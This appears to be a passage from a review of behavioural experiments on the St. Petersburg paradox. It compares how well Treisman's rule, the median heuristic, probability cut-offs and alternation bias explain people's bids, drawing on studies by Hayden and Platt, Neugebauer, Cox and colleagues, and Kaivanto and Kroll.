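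The first possible replication, the 1990 article by Rivero and colleagues, came from the same team. Neugebauer treats it as a second report of the 1989 data, but Hayden and Platt describe the two articles as closely related studies that collected selling prices as well as bids. Bottom and colleagues don't mention selling prices in their abstract, so the 1990 article may contain something new.

### Offers of one or two dollars

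Hayden and Platt's 2009 experiments used payoffs that start at $1, half those of the 1989 game. For these payoffs, Treisman's rule gives a value of $2, while the median payoff is anything from $1 to $2, or $1.50 by convention. The median offer from 220 people asked about an imaginary game was $1.50, and the median bid from 20 Duke University students for a real game was $1.75. Because both figures are below $2, Hayden and Platt preferred the median heuristic.

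The imaginary offers fell into two main clusters:

| Offer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 6% |
| Less than $1 | 26 | 12% |
| $1 | 68 | 31% |
| Between $1 and $2 | 13 | 6% |
| $2 | 43 | 20% |
| More than $2 | 56 | 25% |

Only seven people named $1.50. One in five gave Treisman's answer, while 56 percent gave one in the median range, but a range is easier to match than a single figure. Almost half offered $1 or less. Since the game always pays at least $1, these people were unwilling to risk any money. Lopes's rule about the chance of a loss explains the clusters better than either heuristic. It predicts $2 from people who accept a one-half chance of a loss and $1 from those who don't.

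Participants could also explain their answers. Of 254 comments, 105 referred to the chance of getting a particular outcome, compared with eight about diminishing utility and eight about whether the offer could be trusted or honored. Hayden and Platt counted those 105 comments as support for the median heuristic. But one of their examples came from a person who considered probabilities without using the median, offering $8 and noting a 12.5 percent chance of at least breaking even.

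The real auction was too imprecise to distinguish $1.50 from $2. The experimenter drew a price at random from the game's own payoffs and added or subtracted one cent. Students who had bid more than this price paid it and played. The possible prices were $0.99, $1.01, $1.99, $2.01 and so on, so every bid from $1.02 to $1.98 had the same consequences. A student who valued the game at $1.75 but bid $2 would overpay only at a price of $1.99, which had a one-in-eight chance of being drawn, so the mistake would cost three cents on average.

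The questionnaire, printed in the *Supplement to "The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox"*, included a game that would have distinguished better between the two rules. Its payoffs started at $1 and quadrupled with each toss. The game is worth $4 under Treisman's rule and $2.50 at the midpoint of the median range. Hayden and Platt's article does not report the offers for this game.

### Playing the game many times

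Hayden and Platt's best evidence against Treisman came from asking people about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 repetitions. Treisman's rule gives $2 per game however many games a person plays, because the expected length of each game is always two tosses. But the median payoff per game rises with the number of games, because a longer series is more likely to include a long run of tails. For a single game, the median is between $1 and $2. For two games, the total is $2 with probability 1/4, $3 with probability 1/4, and otherwise at least $4, so the median total is between $3 and $4, or $1.50 to $2 per game.

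People's offers per game also rose with the number of repetitions. They stayed fairly close to the median, but exceeded it for 100 and 1,000 games. A supporter of Treisman could reply that people use his shortcut only for single games, but would then need another explanation for the offers on repeated games.

However, the result doesn't show that people use the median. Someone who ignores small chances should also offer more per game in a long series, because the chances are no longer small. A single game has only a 1 in 32 chance of lasting more than five tosses, but in a series of 100 games there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will.

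The wording of the questions is also a problem. Hayden and Platt described a gamble in which "the whole process is repeated" and asked for the most a person would pay for "it", which seems to mean one price for the whole series. They report offers per game without explaining how they converted the answers. If some people priced the series and others priced each game, the size of the increase would be unreliable.

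Hayden and Platt also concluded that the game's expected value is undefined, so no bid conflicts with theory and there is no paradox. This is wrong in standard probability theory. An expected value is undefined when infinite gains have to be set against infinite losses, as in a bet where you win the payoff of one St. Petersburg game and lose the payoff of another. The ordinary game has only positive payoffs, so its expected value is infinite, not undefined. The median heuristic requires only that the mean be a poor guide to what one play will bring, and Hayden and Platt are right about that.

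### Limiting the number of tosses

Truncating the game caps the payoff at an amount the experimenter can afford, so participants have less reason to doubt the offer. Hayden and Platt asked about games with maximum payoffs from $8 to $32,768. The expected value rose from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median offers stayed at $1.50 or $2. This result counts strongly against the idea that people calculate the expected value and allow only for the bank's limited funds. It fits Treisman's rule, since stopping after five tosses reduces the expected length only from 2 tosses to 1.94. It also fits the idea that people value the game at its median payoff.

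Neugebauer gave each version to different people, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. His largest experiment surveyed 361 people in a student restaurant in Hannover. The payoffs again started at 1, this time in euros. The expected values below follow from the rules of each game.

| Largest payoff | Expected value | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1 |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3 |
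| €50 | €3.78 | €3 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3 |
| €1,000 | €5.98 | €3 |

Offers stopped rising once the largest payoff reached €32. Neugebauer concluded that people ignore outcomes with a probability below 1/32, which is close to what Nicolas Bernoulli had suggested. He found a similar pattern among more than 200 economics students in Granada, who bid their own money in second-price auctions. The median bid was €1.10 when the largest payoff was €16, and between €1.50 and €2 when it was €32 to €1,024.

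Treisman's rule cannot explain a rise from €1 to €3 because it gives about €2 for every game in the table. Neugebauer makes this objection, and it applies equally to the median heuristic, since the middle outcome is the same in all six games.

Neugebauer's case for a cut-off is less secure. It depends on finding no difference between the longer games, but each comparison between two of them in the restaurant survey had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a small effect. He put the chance of detecting it in at least one of three comparisons at 83 percent. He calculated this by multiplying the chances of missing it, which is correct only for independent tests, and these were not independent because all three used the same 85 people.

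He also argued that the alternatives were implausible, because they would require people to get no more pleasure from unlimited wealth than from €32, or to believe that he couldn't pay more than €32. But utility doesn't have to stop rising to produce a flat pattern. Someone with logarithmic utility who counts every toss and considers only the winnings would value the €32 game at €1.96 and the unlimited game at €2. Logarithmic utility does not, however, explain the increase from €1 to €3 in the shorter games.

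A cut-off alone cannot explain the Granada bids either. A person who took full account of every prize up to €32 would value that game at €3.50, about twice what the students bid. Neugebauer accepted that diminishing utility or a dislike of losses must also play a part.

Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, set the prices themselves. They offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine games with payoffs of €2, €4, €8 and so on. Each game had a different maximum number of tosses, from one to nine, and paid nothing if heads never came up. A game's expected value in euros therefore equaled its maximum number of tosses, and its price was always 25 cents less. Participants used their own money, and a random draw determined which of their nine decisions counted.

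Of these 30 people, 87 percent accepted the one-toss game at €0.75 and 63 percent accepted the four-toss game at €3.75. Acceptance fell to 43 percent for six tosses at €5.75 and 17 percent for nine at €8.75. Someone who valued the longer games at Treisman's €4 would accept four tosses and refuse five, while someone who ignored everything after the fifth toss would accept five and refuse six. Acceptance declined gradually, with no sharp drop at either point. Because price and length increased together, the results can't show which of them reduced acceptance.

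More than half the participants paid €4.75 for the five-toss game, which is more than most people offered in the other experiments, after doubling their bids to match. Participants may have taken the printed price, which was close to the expected value, as a sign of what the game was worth. Or people may value the game differently when they accept an offer than when they name a price, as they do in experiments on preference reversals.

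### What people say they would pay

The 1989 bids were imaginary, and Neugebauer's restaurant survey shows that people may not pay what they say they would. After people had stated the most they would pay for the game, the researchers offered to sell it to them for €5. Only 19 of the 99 people who had named €5 or more bought it, and everyone who had named €50 or €100 refused. Hayden and Platt found no significant difference between real and imaginary offers, but only 20 people made real ones, so their result is weak evidence that using real money makes no difference.

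Some of the bids in the 1989 study were therefore probably higher than people would have paid. But hypothetical money can't fully explain why the results agreed with Treisman. When participants could win or lose real money on games with no maximum prize or one of at least €32, the median bids in Granada, in Hayden and Platt's auction and in Neugebauer's later Hannover auctions were between 1.5 and about 2 times the smallest prize. For the 1989 game, that would be $3 to $4.

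Real money doesn't guarantee careful answers either. In an earlier auction with 115 first-year students in Hannover, Neugebauer obtained median bids between €0.10 and €0.99 for games that always paid at least €1. No theory of how people value risk explains why someone would refuse to pay €1 for a guaranteed €1 plus a chance of more. Neugebauer left these results out of his main analysis.

The survey also gives some support to Daniel Bernoulli's view that a game is worth more to a richer person. In games with a maximum of €32 or more, stated offers rose by about €0.75 for each step up an eight-step income scale. Neither Treisman's rule nor the median heuristic explains this. However, the finding is based on stated offers, which were a poor guide to what people would actually pay.

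### Losing money and waiting longer

If people ignore small chances of a large prize, they might also ignore small chances of a large loss. In *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues tested this by turning the prizes into losses. They offered 15 students n euros to accept a game of up to n tosses. If heads first came up on toss i, the student had to pay back 2ⁱ euros. The expected gain from accepting was zero for every n.

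The longest game paid €9 in advance. A student who accepted it would gain money about 88 percent of the time, but had a one-in-512 chance of losing €503. Someone who ignored everything after the fifth toss would expect to gain €4 from it, and should prefer longer games to shorter ones. Instead, 40 percent refused the one-toss game, 67 percent the three-toss game, and refusals kept rising with length.

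The result also counts against the other rules. Treisman's rule gives a loss of about €4 in the longer games, so a person using it should accept a payment of €5 or more. The median loss is never more than €4, so a person using the median should make the same choice. Lopes's rule also favors the longest game over the shortest, because the chance of ending up worse off falls from one half to about one eighth. None of these rules explains why people refuse a small chance of a very large loss, though all of them can explain why people won't pay much for a small chance of a very large gain.

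The threshold may depend on what is at stake. Neugebauer cites Paul Samuelson's remark that it is reasonable to ignore the chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not a small chance of a great disaster. The experiment is therefore evidence against a single threshold for both gains and losses, but people may still use one for gains. Its sample was also very small and unusual, consisting of 15 volunteers who knew they might lose money.

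In a second experiment, Cox, Kroll and colleagues used time instead of money. Fifty students faced a wait of 10 or 45 minutes in a cabin without phones or books. Accepting a game of up to n tosses reduced the wait by n minutes and then added 2ⁱ minutes if heads first came up on toss i. A separate group of 36 chose between more and less risky waits, and 27 preferred more risk. People who like risk should accept all the games, but refusals again rose as the games got longer, and only four of the 50 students became more willing to play.

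Cox, Kroll and colleagues concluded that only risk aversion could explain the choices in the games, and that this conflicted with the separate group's liking for risk. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the longest wait in the separate task was an hour, while the nine-toss game could keep a student in the cabin for more than eight hours. Also, 19 of the 27 risk-seekers had shown only that they would accept an average of two extra minutes for a chance of a much shorter wait.

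### Describing the game toss by toss

Treisman's rule, the median and the cut-offs all assume that people understand the probabilities. *Alternation Bias and Reduction in St. Petersburg Gambles* (Kaivanto and Kroll, 2014) questioned this with three experiments using real money. The experiments compared truncated games described as a series of tosses with the same games described as a single draw from a list of payoffs and probabilities. The two forms are mathematically identical, but people consistently valued the series of tosses less.

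This fits alternation bias, the belief that heads becomes more likely after tails. A fairly small error of this kind has a large effect. Suppose that someone playing the 1989 game thinks the first toss is fair but that every later toss has a 60 percent chance of heads. The expected value is then

2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.12 + … = $7.

If the chance of heads on the later tosses were 75 percent, the average payoff would be $4. A person who assumed those odds could therefore average the payoffs correctly and still arrive at Treisman's figure. Hayden and Platt's 20 auction participants all gave the correct probabilities when asked, which makes such a large error less likely, though people can know the odds and still feel that heads is due. The 1989 study didn't offer its participants the single-draw version, so it can't show how much of their caution came from the description.

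### Expertise, and the comparison of bids with preferences

Later research does little to explain the differences between experts and novices. In 2007 Neugebauer ran auctions for two groups at LUISS, a university in Rome. The median bid was €1 among eleven first-year master's students and €6 among nine MBA students. The difference was statistically significant, but the MBA students were bidding for a game with a maximum payoff of €100 and the others for a game with no maximum. The groups may also have differed in age, income and work experience, and MBA students are not necessarily experts in probability. The €100 game has an expected value of only €4.28, so at least half the MBA students bid more than that, which greater skill at calculation is unlikely to explain.

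None of these later experiments repeated the study's comparison of people's bids for several versions of the game with their preferences among them. Neugebauer's restaurant survey came closest because it asked for a price and then offered a sale, but each person considered only one game. The evidence that experts departed from Treisman's rule in 1989 therefore still comes from a single sample.
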